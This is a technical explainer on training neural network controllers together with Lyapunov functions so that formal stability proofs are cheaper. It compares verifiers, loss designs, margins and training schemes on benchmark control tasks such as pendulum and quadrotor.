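# Training neural controllers to be easier to verify alongside a Lyapunov function

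## What has to be proved, and why does the controller affect the cost?

A feedback controller is a rule that takes the current state of a machine, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and returns a command for its motors. In a neural controller, this rule is a trained neural network. It can succeed in thousands of simulated runs and still fail from a starting state that nobody tried. Control theory can rule out such failures with a proof that covers every state in a region. The proof uses a second function of the state, called a Lyapunov function, which behaves like a measure of energy. If its value keeps falling, the machine must come to rest at its target. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the theory in 1892.

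Since 2019 several research groups have trained a neural controller and a Lyapunov function together, then run a verifier, a program that attempts the proof. The attempt may take seconds or a whole working day. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, needed 8.9 hours to verify the controller of a simulated drone. Training it took 7.5 minutes when Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, reran the code. Verification took so much longer partly because the task would be hard with any controller, and partly because of the particular controller that training produced, which a designer can influence.

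### The conditions

The machine is in state x, receives command u, and is in state x' one time step later. Its physics determines x' by x' = f(x, u), and the controller π gives u = π(x). Substituting the second equation into the first gives x' = f(x, π(x)), so the next state depends only on the current one. The machine and controller together are called the closed loop. The target state is the closed loop's equilibrium x*. Once the closed loop reaches x*, it stays there. For a drone, x* could be hovering motionless at a chosen point.

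A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state. It must be zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and it must fall along every trajectory of the closed loop. The last requirement is the decrease condition. In discrete time, where the controller acts in short steps, it usually reads

V(x') − V(x) ≤ −κ V(x)

with a fixed κ between 0 and 1. Each step then removes at least the fraction κ of the current value. With κ = 0.1, V halves within seven steps.

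In continuous time the state has a velocity instead of a successor, dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), and the condition concerns the slope of V in the direction of motion:

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) use this version in *Neural Lyapunov Control*. It requires the gradient of V, so they build V from smooth units and rule out the popular ReLU, which passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The discrete version needs no gradient, but it puts one network inside another, because V(x') is V(f(x, π(x))).

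The first two requirements need not burden the verifier at all. Yang and colleagues define

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁

where φ is a network, R is a matrix that training adjusts, I is the identity matrix, ε is a small positive number and the double bars stand for a sum of absolute values. Both terms vanish at the equilibrium, and the second is positive everywhere else, whatever values training gives to the weights. The same trick works for the controller: subtracting the network's output at x* and adding the correct resting command makes x* an equilibrium by design. What remains for the verifier is the decrease.

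Motors have limits, so we cannot expect V to fall from every state. Verifiers therefore work on a region of interest, usually a box B around the equilibrium. As Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) point out in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, proving that V decreases throughout B does not make B safe. The state can leave B while V is falling, and the proof does not cover states outside B. The solution is to use a sublevel set, the set of all states where V is below a threshold ρ. A trajectory along which V falls cannot leave this set, because V would have to rise to ρ.

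Yang and colleagues combine the two ideas into one statement for the verifier to prove. For every state x in B, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x' lies in B. If this holds, then from any state in B with V(x) < ρ, the next state is also in B and has a smaller V, so the same argument applies at every later step. V therefore shrinks towards zero and the state converges to the equilibrium. The states from which the closed loop converges form its region of attraction (ROA). The states in B with V below ρ are a certified ROA, the part of that region for which convergence has been proved. A larger ρ certifies a larger region, so Yang and colleagues search for the largest provable ρ by bisection, which can require several runs of the verifier for a single certificate.

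Continuous-time systems need one more check. In discrete time, the statement above already checks whether the next state is inside the box. A continuous trajectory can leave the box only by crossing a face, so *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) requires that the velocity not point outwards wherever V is below the threshold on a face.

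### The usual test systems

Most of the measurements in this field come from five simulated control tasks. In the inverted pendulum, a motor at the pivot must bring a pendulum to rest pointing upwards. The state has two dimensions, angle and angular speed. In path tracking, a vehicle steers itself back onto a curved path, and the two dimensions are its distance from the path and its heading error. In cart-pole, a cart balances a hinged pole by moving back and forth, and the state has four dimensions. PVTOL (planar vertical take-off and landing) involves an aircraft that moves in a vertical plane under two thrusts. In the planar quadrotor task, a drone confined to a vertical plane must hover using two rotors. These last two tasks each have six state dimensions.

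Systems with the same name can differ between experiments. Shi and colleagues run the pendulum with motor limits of 8.15 and 1.02 times the greatest torque that gravity can exert on it, and the lower limit is barely enough to hold the pendulum horizontal. Yang and colleagues introduced versions with output feedback, in which the controller receives only sensor readings, such as an angle or a few lidar distances, and another network estimates the rest of the state. The estimation errors add dimensions, so the pendulum has four and the quadrotor, in a version that leaves out sideways motion, has eight. Dimension matters more than anything else in this list, because a grid with a hundred steps along each axis has ten thousand cells in two dimensions and a trillion in six.

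### Four kinds of verifier

**SMT solvers** decide whether a logical formula has a solution. Chang and colleagues give the solver dReal a formula satisfied by any state in the region, outside a tiny ball around the equilibrium, where V is not positive or its slope along the motion is not negative. If dReal reports that the formula has no solution, that result is always correct, so the conditions hold. Otherwise it returns a state that satisfies the formula up to a small numerical error, so the counterexample may be spurious. The search can be slow because the solver prunes and splits boxes of states until the formula is clearly false on each, the underlying problem is NP-hard, and a general solver makes little use of a network's layered structure. In Chang and colleagues' runs, dReal took about 760 times as long for a two-link balancing robot with four state dimensions as for the pendulum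 with two, even though the controllers were linear. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) found in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* that such solvers scale poorly in discrete time with neural controllers.

**Mixed-integer linear programming** (MILP) maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. It suits ReLU networks because they are made of linear pieces, and a 0–1 variable for each unit can record which piece applies. Dai and colleagues use a MILP solver to find the maximum violation of the decrease condition over the box. A maximum of zero proves that the condition holds throughout the box. If the maximum is positive, the solver also returns the point where the violation is largest. The solver spends its time searching a tree of 0–1 choices. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the number of 0–1 variables,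 which is proportional to the number of neurons, though in practice the solver skips much of the tree.

MILP also requires every part of the problem to be piecewise linear, including the physics, so Dai and colleagues replaced the equations of motion with a ReLU network fitted to simulated data. For a three-dimensional quadrotor, they accepted a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴, compared with about 10⁻⁶ for their other systems, because a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. Wu and colleagues avoided the fitted model by enclosing the true equations between piecewise-linear bounds.

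**Bound propagation with branch-and-bound** gives up exactness on each box of states for speed. The leading program of this kind is α,β-CROWN. Li and colleagues describe how it bounds each nonlinear operation in the closed loop with one straight line above and another below. It then combines these lines from the output back to the input to get a single linear function that provably lies below the quantity being checked. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to compute. If that minimum has the right sign, the condition holds throughout the box. If not, the program cuts the box in two and tries again, because the lines fit better on smaller boxes.

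One such pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, so the running time depends mainly on the number of boxes. The eight-dimensional quadrotor of Shi and colleagues required 2.7 billion. Before processing any boxes, the program usually briefly runs projected gradient descent (PGD), a fast search for a violating state that can refute the condition but never prove it. If the program reaches the time limit without a proof or a refutation, it returns "unknown". The approach compares well with MILP on the same controller. For a cart-pole controller trained with the code of Wu and colleagues, Yang and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds and the MILP verifier took 448. MILP was faster on the two-dimensional pendulum, mainly because α,β-CROWN takes some seconds to start.

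**Sampling with a Lipschitz constant** needs no solver. The verifier evaluates the decrease condition at each point of a grid. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change per unit change of its input, so if V falls by enough at a point, the condition also holds in a region around it. Each evaluation takes very little time, so the total time depends mainly on the number of points. A controller or Lyapunov function with a larger constant needs a finer grid, and halving the spacing in six dimensions multiplies the number of points by 64.

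### Same behaviour, different cost

All four methods work from the formula of the closed loop, or from constants derived from it, rather than from its behaviour alone. Two controllers that issue the same command in every state can therefore differ widely in the length of their proofs. A toy system shows this. It is a one-dimensional version of an example that Yang and colleagues use for another purpose.

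Let the state be a single number with x' = x + 0.1u, and let the controller be u = −x. The closed loop is x' = 0.9x, and with V(x) = x² the change in V is 0.81x² − x² = −0.19x². Pencil and paper settle the matter in one line. A verifier, however, receives a network, and for x above 0 a network can express the same control law as

u = k·ReLU(x) − (k + 1)·ReLU(x)

with two separate neurons and any number k. The two terms cancel down to −x. For k = 0 only one neuron does any work, and for k = 40 two large outputs almost annihilate each other. No simulation could tell the two controllers apart.

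Now let the verifier use interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, which passes a lowest and a highest value through each operation and forgets how the values depend on one another. Take a cell of states from a to a + w. Each neuron outputs something between a and a + w. The highest value of the command combines the highest output of the first neuron with the lowest output of the second, although no single state produces both:

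k(a + w) − (k + 1)a = −a + kw

The next state is then at most (a + w) + 0.1(−a + kw) = 0.9a + (1 + 0.1k)w. To be sure that V falls, the verifier must compare the largest possible V(x') with the smallest possible V(x), which is a². It succeeds only if 0.9a + (1 + 0.1k)w is less than a, in other words if

w < 0.1a / (1 + 0.1k)

A cell's width can be almost a tenth of its distance from the equilibrium when k = 0, but only a fiftieth when k = 40. If each cell starts where the last one ended, it can therefore reach about 10 per cent further out when k = 0 and 2 per cent further out when k = 40. Covering the states from 0.1 to 1 takes about 25 cells for k = 0 and about 117 for k = 40.

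The ratio of nearly five is modest in one dimension, but if it applied separately along each axis of a six-dimensional quadrotor, it would grow to about ten thousand. The counts also depend on how fast the designer requires the system to converge. Those above require only that the Lyapunov function decrease at all. Requiring κ = 0.1 raises them to 49 and 238, because the requirement uses part of the margin that absorbed the verifier's error.

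With a better verifier such as α,β-CROWN, the number of cells in this example doesn't depend on k, which limits what the example can show. On positive states the inputs to both ReLUs have a known sign, and α,β-CROWN represents such ReLUs exactly. It adds the coefficients k and −(k + 1) to get −1 before it puts in any numbers, so k cancels. If it also bounds each square from above by a chord and from below by the tangent at the middle of the cell, the upper bound on the change in V is −0.19a² + w²/4. Cells can then be 0.87 times as wide as their distance from the equilibrium, and four of them cover the range from 0.1 to 1 for any k.

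Linear bounds are no longer immune to large cancelling weights when a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative. On a cell from −h to h, both units are undecided in this way, and the verifier must enclose each of them between two different lines. At x = 0, the upper bound on the two neurons' joint output is then kh/2, while the true value is 0, so the error grows with k. The difficulty of verification therefore depends on both the controller and the verifier. Large weights that cancel make verification harder everywhere with interval arithmetic, and wherever units are undecided with linear bounds.

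### Why train the two together?

Dai and colleagues observe that the decrease condition constrains the controller as much as the Lyapunov function, since V(x') depends on the command. A designer who fixes the controller first can only adjust V, which rules out any short proof that needs a different controller. If both can be adjusted, there are usually many stabilising controllers, each with many possible Lyapunov functions, and some of these pairs have much shorter proofs than others.

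Ordinary training has no particular tendency to find them. The standard method searches for states that violate the condition and adjusts the weights until the violations disappear. Once V falls at every state in the training set, this part of the loss is zero and no longer changes the weights, however small the decrease in V and even if the weights are large and mostly cancel each other out. In the toy system, the loss on violations is identical for k = 0 and k = 40. Shi and colleagues give this as the reason a model with no discoverable counterexample can still take hours to verify. There may be no violations left at individual states, but the bounds that the verifier computes over whole boxes are still too loose to confirm it. They call a model verification-friendly if those bounds become tight enough after little splitting.

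The designer has to add the preference for short proofs deliberately. Yang and colleagues do this by including a penalty on the size of the weights in their loss. In the toy system, a penalty on the absolute values of the output weights would be 81 at k = 40 and 1 at k = 0. Certified training is more direct because it minimises the verifier's own bounds. Either addition competes with other aims, above all a large region of attraction, so a faster proof is a clear gain only if the certified region has not shrunk.

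### Why proofs are hard near the equilibrium

The permitted cell width is also proportional to a, the distance from the equilibrium, so cells must shrink toward zero width as they approach it. Each further tenfold reduction in a requires as many additional cells as the one before.

| Verifier and controller | Cells from 0.1 to 1 | Cells from 0.01 to 1 | Cells from 0.001 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic, k = 0 | 25 | 49 | 73 |
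| Interval arithmetic, k = 40 | 117 | 233 | 349 |
| Linear bounds, any k | 4 | 8 | 12 |

No finite number of cells can cover the region all the way to 0. On a cell that begins at the equilibrium, the smallest possible V(x) is 0 while the upper bound on V(x') is positive, however narrow the cell is. The closed loop behaves correctly there, but V is already close to 0, so the decrease that the verifier must detect vanishes. Close enough to the equilibrium, any error in the verifier's bounds, however small, is larger than that decrease. Better bounds reduce the number of cells per factor of ten, but with this V they don't remove the problem.

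A different V can remove this error in simple cases. With V(x) = |x|, the change on the positive side is exactly −0.1x, so linear bounds are exact and a single cell from 0 to 1 is enough, even though it includes the equilibrium. The bounds would not be exact on a cell that straddles the equilibrium, because |x| has a kink there. Yang and colleagues, whose neural V is also made of linear pieces, changed the splitting rule of α,β-CROWN so that it tends to cut cells at the equilibrium, reasoning that the bounds must be tightest there. The toy system suggests one reason such cuts help, which is that they keep the kink out of a cell's interior. With real machines, sines and products in the equations of motion reintroduce some error.

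Most authors therefore relax the condition close to the target. Chang and colleagues leave out a small ball and argue that deviations inside it are physically insignificant. For continuous time, Li and colleagues leave out a small inner sublevel set and then prove that every trajectory from the certified region enters it in finite time. Others tolerate a small violation of the condition, and the sample code of Li and colleagues accepts one of up to one millionth. In the toy system, that tolerance would let interval arithmetic cover the remaining gap with one last cell of width 0.001 for k = 0, or 0.0002 for k = 40, but V could then rise very slightly inside that cell.

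Wu and colleagues worked out what such a relaxation still guarantees. They require V to fall by at least a fixed amount ζ at each step from any state outside a small box of half-width ε around the equilibrium. A trajectory that starts in the certified region at x₀ must then enter the box within about V(x₀)/ζ steps, because V would otherwise become negative, which the conditions forbid. The trajectory may leave the box again, but it then stays near the equilibrium and returns to the box infinitely often if V and the controller have finite Lipschitz constants, ε is small enough, and the command at the target is close to the correct resting command. How near it stays depends on ε and on the Lipschitz constants of V, the controller and the machine, so a steep controller weakens this guarantee as well as lengthening the proof.

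## How do losses on Lyapunov violations shape the controller?

The usual training loss adds up the amounts by which sampled states violate the Lyapunov conditions. Chang and colleagues call their version the Lyapunov risk, and most later losses are variations on it. For sampled states x₁ to x_N, with the equilibrium at 0, it is

L = (1/N) Σ [ max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, ∇V(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ, π(xᵢ))) ] + V(0)²

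The first term is positive at states where V is negative. The second is positive where V rises along the motion, and equals the rate of increase there. The last grows as V at the equilibrium moves away from zero, so designers can drop it if their formula for V guarantees V(0) = 0. The samples are unlabeled states, so a training program can add new ones at any time.

The controller appears only in the second term. Where that term is positive, the chain rule gives its gradient with respect to the controller's weights β as

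∇V(x)ᵀ · ∂f/∂u · ∂π/∂β

The factors, from right to left, describe how the command depends on the weights, how the velocity depends on the command, and how the rate of change of V depends on the velocity. In discrete time the formula is the same, except that the slope of V is taken at the next state x'. Training therefore shifts the command in whatever direction makes the current V fall faster. The loss contains no other information about good control, so if V slopes the wrong way early in training, the controller's corrections go the wrong way too. The same term also trains V, so a violation can disappear either because the motion improved or because V changed to fit the motion.

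A true Lyapunov function and its controller give a loss of zero, but other functions can too. The loss is computed only at sampled states, and V can rise between them. Chang and colleagues used 500 samples for a pendulum whose region of interest is a disc of radius 6, or one for every 0.23 units of area. For a hovering aircraft with six state dimensions they used 1,000, equivalent to about three along each axis. Even a loss of zero at every state would not be enough, because no term requires V to be strictly positive or strictly decreasing. The function V = 0 gives zero loss everywhere with any controller, but a verifier would reject it immediately.

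The same leniency affects the controller. Each max(0, ·) is a hinge, which is flat wherever the condition holds. Suppose the one-dimensional system x' = x + 0.1u has the controller u = −gx, with a trainable gain g and V fixed at x². At g = −1 the state grows by a tenth each step, so V rises and training increases g. As soon as g passes 0, V falls everywhere, the loss is zero and training stops. If it stops at g = 0.01, V falls by only 0.2 per cent per step. The controller is correct, but verifying it with interval arithmetic requires each cell to be no wider than 0.1g times its distance from the equilibrium. Covering the states from 0.1 to 1 then takes about 2,300 cells, compared with 25 for g = 1.

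One remedy is to smooth the hinge. *Hyperlyve* (2026), which trains a Lyapunov network for a pendulum under a neural controller, replaces it with the softplus function log(1 + eˢ), where s is the violation. The slope of softplus is 0.5 at the boundary and about 0.05 at s = −3, so states that barely satisfy a condition still influence the weights. Part of that influence can be wasted, because once all the conditions hold, multiplying V by ten also lowers the loss without changing the closed loop.

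### Margins

Most designers keep the hinge and add a margin m, so that the decrease term becomes

max(0, V(x') − V(x) + m)

Training now continues until V falls by at least m at every sample. The verifier only has to prove a smaller decrease, so its bounds can be off by up to the difference without the proof failing.

In the toy system, training with a margin of a tenth of V stops at g ≈ 0.51. Interval arithmetic then needs about 46 cells to prove that V falls. But if the verifier must prove the same 10 per cent decrease that training aimed for, it has no room for error, and no cell passes, however narrow. A margin eases verification only if training requires a larger decrease than the certificate does. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train with a loss that requires a fixed decrease δ, but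 verify only that V falls. Wu and colleagues also use different constants in the loss and the verified condition. Dai and colleagues and Yang and colleagues use the same κV in both, so the margin certifies a speed of convergence, and the verifier has room for error only where training exceeded the required decrease. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) likewise uses the same state-dependent margin for training and verification.

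A constant margin δ is impossible to satisfy near the equilibrium, where V is smaller than δ and so cannot decrease by δ. With V = x² and δ = 0.01, every state within 0.1 of the equilibrium counts as a violation, whatever the controller does. If the training set includes such states, their loss keeps pushing the gain towards g = 10, at which the controller reaches the equilibrium in a single step, far more aggressively than the task needs.

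A constant margin also depends on the scale of V. Multiplying V by 100 makes every decrease 100 times larger, so training can meet the margin without changing the controller. This doesn't make verification easier, because the errors in the verifier's bounds grow by the same factor. A margin proportional to V avoids both problems, because it vanishes at the equilibrium and rescaling V changes both sides of the condition equally. It still needs a lower bound on V, since training could otherwise shrink the violations by shrinking V. It also helps least near the equilibrium, where the margin is smallest and proofs are hardest.

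In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) rescale every state variable to lie between −1 and 1 and use a margin of ε‖x‖². They require V to be at least this large, which rules out the solution V = 0, and to fall at least this fast. They argue that a large ε forces the controller to issue strong commands and can make training diverge. A small ε, they say, leaves the system slow to converge, and the proof can stall if ε is below the SMT solver's numerical tolerance. But a large ε does not necessarily force strong commands, because their loss does not prevent V from growing instead.

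Like earlier groups, Hu and colleagues exclude a small ball around the equilibrium from the solver's check, but they also analyse the ball separately, using a linear approximation of the closed loop and a quadratic Lyapunov function. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) similarly uses an analytical bound for the inner neighbourhood and the solver only for the outer shell, where the quantity it checks can stay a fixed distance below zero.

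Designers can also change how much each sample counts. Dai and colleagues take a p-norm of the violations. With p = 1, all violating samples count equally. With p = 4, a sample with twice the violation has eight times the weight, and with p = ∞ only the worst sample matters. Hu and colleagues instead place extra samples along the edge of the excluded ball, because their solver is prone to fail there.

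How much the choice of margin, norm or sample weighting shortens a proof is unknown. None of the experiments by Chang et al., Dai et al., Wu et al., Yang et al., or Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared verification times for the same system trained with different margins, norms or sample weightings. The cell counts above come from a one-dimensional calculation, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect on a quadrotor.

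### A growing training set or the worst violation

A fixed set of samples is unlikely to be enough. Wu and colleagues report that training on one set of uniformly random states fails to produce functions that pass verification. The standard solution is counterexample-guided training, which repeatedly searches for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions and trains on them. Dai and colleagues compare two ways of using these states.

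Both methods start with the worst violating state, which the MILP solver finds. The first method adds this state to a training set, along with other violating states the solver found during its search. It then runs gradient descent on the whole set until the loss is zero or training hits an epoch limit, and calls the solver again.

The second method, min-max training, has no training set. It treats the largest violation over the whole box as the loss and takes one gradient step to reduce it. This requires the derivative of a solver's answer, which looks awkward but is not. Once the solver has finished, the program fixes all the 0–1 variables at their final values and keeps only the constraints that hold with equality. The solution s then satisfies a linear system As = b, whose entries depend on the weights, and the maximum is

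cᵀA⁻¹b + d

A program can differentiate this formula. The gradient is valid as long as a tiny change in the weights does not alter which linear pieces of the networks are active.

Min-max training needs a full solver run for each gradient step, while the training-set method can take many steps per run. This made the training-set method much faster on the pendulum, where it took 8.4 seconds against 224 for min-max training. On a three-dimensional quadrotor with twelve state dimensions, min-max training took 65.7 hours on average, and the training-set method had not finished after five days. Dai and colleagues suspect that the training-set method overfits, because a limited number of counterexamples cannot represent a twelve-dimensional region and repairing V at those states creates violations elsewhere. As evidence, they show that the loss for a planar quadrotor fluctuated wildly with the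 training-set method but fell steadily with min-max training. They call the comparison not yet conclusive, and they averaged only three runs for the largest system.

These times cover the whole of training, so they don't show whether min-max produces controllers that are easier to verify. It may not, because min-max training also stops once the largest violation is within about a millionth of zero, and can leave the decrease just as slight as the plain hinge does. An exact MILP solver can still confirm such a controller, but a verifier with looser bounds may need a lot of splitting.

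### Solver or gradient search

The advantage of a solver inside the training loop is that training ends with a proof. Chang and colleagues can add spurious counterexamples from dReal to the training set without harm, because the loss at those states is computed from the networks, not the solver. With their linear controllers, the solver took only about 2 per cent as long as the learning for the pendulum and 8 per cent for the two-link robot. Wu and colleagues found that the solver became the bottleneck with neural controllers.

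They therefore put PGD in front of the solver. Starting from a random state, the search repeats the step

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ[V(x') − V(x)]) )

where α is a step size and Π moves any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge. A handful of such steps costs little more than a few evaluations of the networks, and many searches can run side by side. Each weight update then uses three groups of states: a random draw from a store of earlier ones, the violating states that PGD has just found, and every counterexample that the solver has ever returned. The random draw keeps the training set from growing without limit, and it protects regions with few counterexamples from distortion. The solver runs only after a fixed number of updates.

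Wu and colleagues also tested the loop without PGD and with dReal in place of the MILP solver. The table's path-tracking results with PGD are from the runs that started from a linear controller.

| Search for counterexamples | Solver | Pendulum: time, success | Path tracking: time, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, then solver | MILP | 8.1 s, 100% | 9.8 s, 100% |
| Solver only | MILP | over 300 s, 80% | over 550 s, 10% |
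| PGD, then solver | dReal | 6.0 s, 100% | 421 s, 60% |

On the pendulum, the choice of solver hardly mattered once PGD did most of the searching. On path tracking, both the solver and PGD mattered. The average certified area also fell, from 8 with PGD to 1.1 without it, but Wu and colleagues count a failed run as an area of zero. At a success rate of 10 per cent, an average of 1.1 implies about 11 for the successful runs. Dropping PGD therefore seems to have made runs slower and less reliable without shrinking the certified region.

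PGD can miss violations, and which ones it misses depends on the function it maximizes. Wu and colleagues maximize the raw difference V(x') − V(x), which has a slope even where V decreases. Hu and colleagues maximize the hinge loss, which is flat at every state that satisfies the conditions with the required margin, so a search that starts at such a state does not move. As alternatives or complements to PGD, they offer a generator network trained to output violating states and a particle swarm, in which many candidate states move towards the worst violations found so far without using gradients.

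Yang and colleagues remove the solver from training altogether. They use PGD to find all the counterexamples and run α,β-CROWN to check the conditions only after training. The verifier certified the controllers for all five of their main tasks, in times ranging from 33 seconds for a pendulum to 8.9 hours for the quadrotor with lidar. Keeping the verifier out of training clearly saves time on that quadrotor, where five rounds of feedback at 8.9 hours each would take almost two days.

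The result shows that PGD can be enough, but not that PGD is the reason training worked. Yang and colleagues did not repeat the training with counterexamples from a solver. Their loss also includes a penalty on the weights and requires the Lyapunov function to decrease only inside a sublevel set. When they required the decrease over the whole box, PGD kept finding violations for the quadrotor throughout training.

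Ledesma Martin and Pauli had more difficulty on much smaller problems. They run PGD every ten epochs and then call a mixed-integer solver. For the pendulum with an ordinary ReLU network as V, it took an average of 5.4 rounds of training and checking before a controller passed. With a quadratic V, the first round succeeded every time. Some checks may have failed because the solver approximates the physics, not because PGD missed violations. Either way, a controller that survives PGD can still fail the formal check, and the number of rounds needed to pass depends on the form of V. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) lists a strong PGD search as a separate, empirical form of checking for systems where formal verification is hard to scale up.

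### Starting from a linear controller

All these methods start from an existing controller and Lyapunov function, and whether they succeed can depend on that starting point. With random weights, V has an arbitrary shape, so its gradient pushes the controller in arbitrary directions. The controller may also drive the state away from the equilibrium, in which case no Lyapunov function exists for V to approximate. Flattening V towards zero may then be the easiest way to reduce the loss.

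The usual way out is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard tool of control engineering. The designer approximates the machine near its equilibrium by a linear system, x' ≈ Ax + Bu, with state and command measured from their resting values. A routine calculation then finds the matrix K for which the controller u = −Kx minimises the sum over time of

xᵀQx + uᵀRu

The matrices Q and R set the penalties on deviations from the target and on strong commands. The resulting controller stabilises the real machine in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and the calculation also produces a quadratic Lyapunov function. It takes less than a second for the standard test systems.

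Chang and colleagues simply use the LQR solution as the initial controller, which is possible because theirs is linear, and give V random weights. A neural controller first has to learn the linear rule. Ledesma Martin and Pauli do this in three phases, based on the procedure of Wu and colleagues:

1. The controller imitates the LQR for 1,000 epochs. The loss is the squared difference between the two commands at sampled states, and V plays no part.
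2. The controller stays fixed while V trains for 500 epochs on violations of the Lyapunov conditions, with PGD adding new violating states every tenth epoch. V thereby acquires a sensible shape before it has any influence on the controller.
3. Both networks train together for 500 epochs, and the solver then attempts the proof. If it fails, its counterexamples join the training set for good and the phase starts again, up to a limit of 15 minutes per run.

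The third phase matters because an LQR does not account for motor limits. Dai and colleagues observed that their LQR failed from states where it commanded more thrust than the rotors could deliver.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli write that joint training from random weights often fails to converge, and Chang and colleagues also describe it as hard, but neither gives a failure rate. Training can also succeed without starting from the LQR. Dai and colleagues began with arbitrary weights on a small box around the pendulum's equilibrium, where training took a few minutes, then enlarged the box in stages, reusing the networks each time. The largest box took up to three hours. Hu and colleagues pretrain V, rather than the controller, to match a multiple of ‖x‖². The gradient of V then points away from the equilibrium everywhere, so the first corrections to the controller push the state inwards.

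Only Wu and colleagues compared two starting controllers directly. For path tracking, they started from either the LQR or a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which had learned by trial and error to stay close to the path. Every run succeeded from both starts. The average certified area was 8 from the LQR and 9 from reinforcement learning, but the latter needed an extra 155 seconds of preparation. Training and verification together took 9.8 ± 4 seconds from the LQR and 14 ± 11 seconds from reinforcement learning. These times vary too much to conclude that either start makes the proof easier.

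## Over which states should the loss demand a decrease?

A certificate only needs V to decrease inside the certified region, so the violation loss doesn't have to cover the whole box. On larger systems, most of the box lies outside that region. Demanding a decrease there adds nothing to the guarantee and can make training impossible.

### A decrease throughout the box

In the older practice, training and verification first establish that V falls everywhere in the box except in a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The designer then looks for the largest sublevel set that fits inside the box and uses it as the certified ROA. Wu and colleagues find the threshold ρ with a MILP solver. They minimise V over a shell around the box, thick enough to contain every outside state that the closed loop can reach from the box in one step, and set ρ just below that minimum. A trajectory that starts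 with V below ρ cannot land in the shell, because V would have to rise. Ledesma Martin and Pauli still worked this way in late 2026.

Yang and colleagues use the two-dimensional original of the toy system, whose closed loop is x' = 0.9x, to show how much of the region this practice can miss. V is the squared distance from the centre, the box is the square from −1 to 1 in both directions, and κ = 0.1. V(x') is 0.81V(x), which is below the required 0.9V(x). Every state in the square moves straight towards the centre, so the whole square belongs to the ROA. The two-step practice certifies only the disc of radius 1, which is the largest sublevel set that fits in the square, because the smallest value of V on the square's edge is 1, at the midpoints of the sides.

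The disc covers 79 per cent of the square, but in higher dimensions the corners take up far more of the volume. For the same system in six dimensions, the largest ball that fits in the box covers only 8 per cent of it, and in eight dimensions 1.6 per cent.

The first step causes a worse problem when motors are weak. An example is the system x' = 1.1x + 0.1u, where x' is the next state, the command u is limited to between −1 and 1, and the box runs from −2 to 2. Without control, the state drifts away from the equilibrium at 0. At x = 1 the strongest inward command only just holds the state in place, and beyond 1 the state moves outwards whatever the controller does. A continuous controller that stabilises the equilibrium must therefore leave some other state unchanged, either between 0 and 1 or at 1. V cannot fall there because x' = x, so no such controller can satisfy the decrease condition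 over this box with any V, however long training continues.

Something similar may explain why PGD kept finding violations for the planar quadrotor when Yang and colleagues required V to decrease over the whole box, which allowed tilts of up to 90 degrees and speeds of up to 4 metres per second. Those violations ruled out a proof, and the same happened with the lidar quadrotor. Yang and colleagues say the old condition requires the whole box to lie within the ROA. That claim is slightly too strong, because V can also decrease along a trajectory that leaves the box, but the one-dimensional system shows how an oversized box can make training fail. Yang and colleagues don't report how many runs or settings they tried with the old condition, so some quadrotor controller might still satisfy it.

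### A decrease only below the threshold

Their solution is to require V to decrease only in S, the set of states in the box where V is below ρ. But S changes shape whenever V does, and α,β-CROWN and MILP solvers are built to work on a fixed region such as a box. The verifier's condition and the training loss therefore both cover every state in the box, but still require a decrease only in S.

Two quantities measure what can go wrong at a state x:

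F(x) = V(x') − (1 − κ)V(x)

H(x') = Σᵢ [ max(0, x'ᵢ − bᵢ) + max(0, aᵢ − x'ᵢ) ]

F is positive if V falls too slowly. H is the sum of the distances by which the next state x' overshoots the box, whose sides run from aᵢ to bᵢ, and is zero if x' lies inside. Every state x in the box must have either V(x) ≥ ρ, or both F ≤ 0 and H = 0.

Training needs a single number instead of a logical statement. The "and" becomes a sum, ReLU(F) + c₀H, where c₀ is a positive weight. Neither term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both are. Without the ReLU around F, a steep fall in V could compensate for leaving the box. The "or" becomes a minimum, because the smaller of two numbers is at most zero exactly when at least one of them is. The loss at a state is therefore

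ReLU( min( ReLU(F(x)) + c₀H(x'), ρ − V(x) ) )

If this is zero for every state in the box, S is a certified ROA, because each step from a state in S stays in S and decreases V. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. V has a positive minimum over the part of the box outside any small ball around the equilibrium, so the state must eventually enter the ball and stay there.

The proof allows S to touch the faces of the box, because H keeps trajectories from crossing them. In the example with the square, V is 2 at the corners, so any ρ above 2 certifies the whole square instead of the disc. The one-dimensional system with weak motors also becomes tractable. With u = −2x, clipped to ±1, and V(x) = x², the condition holds for κ = 0.1 as long as |x| is below about 0.66. States further out have V ≥ ρ, so they no longer count as violations.

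Yang and colleagues recompute ρ at each training iteration. They use PGD to find the smallest value of V on the faces of the box, then multiply it by a factor γ greater than 1, so that S extends to the faces and would continue beyond them. They also start with a small box and gradually enlarge it. With this version of the loss, PGD quickly stopped finding violations during training for the lidar quadrotor.

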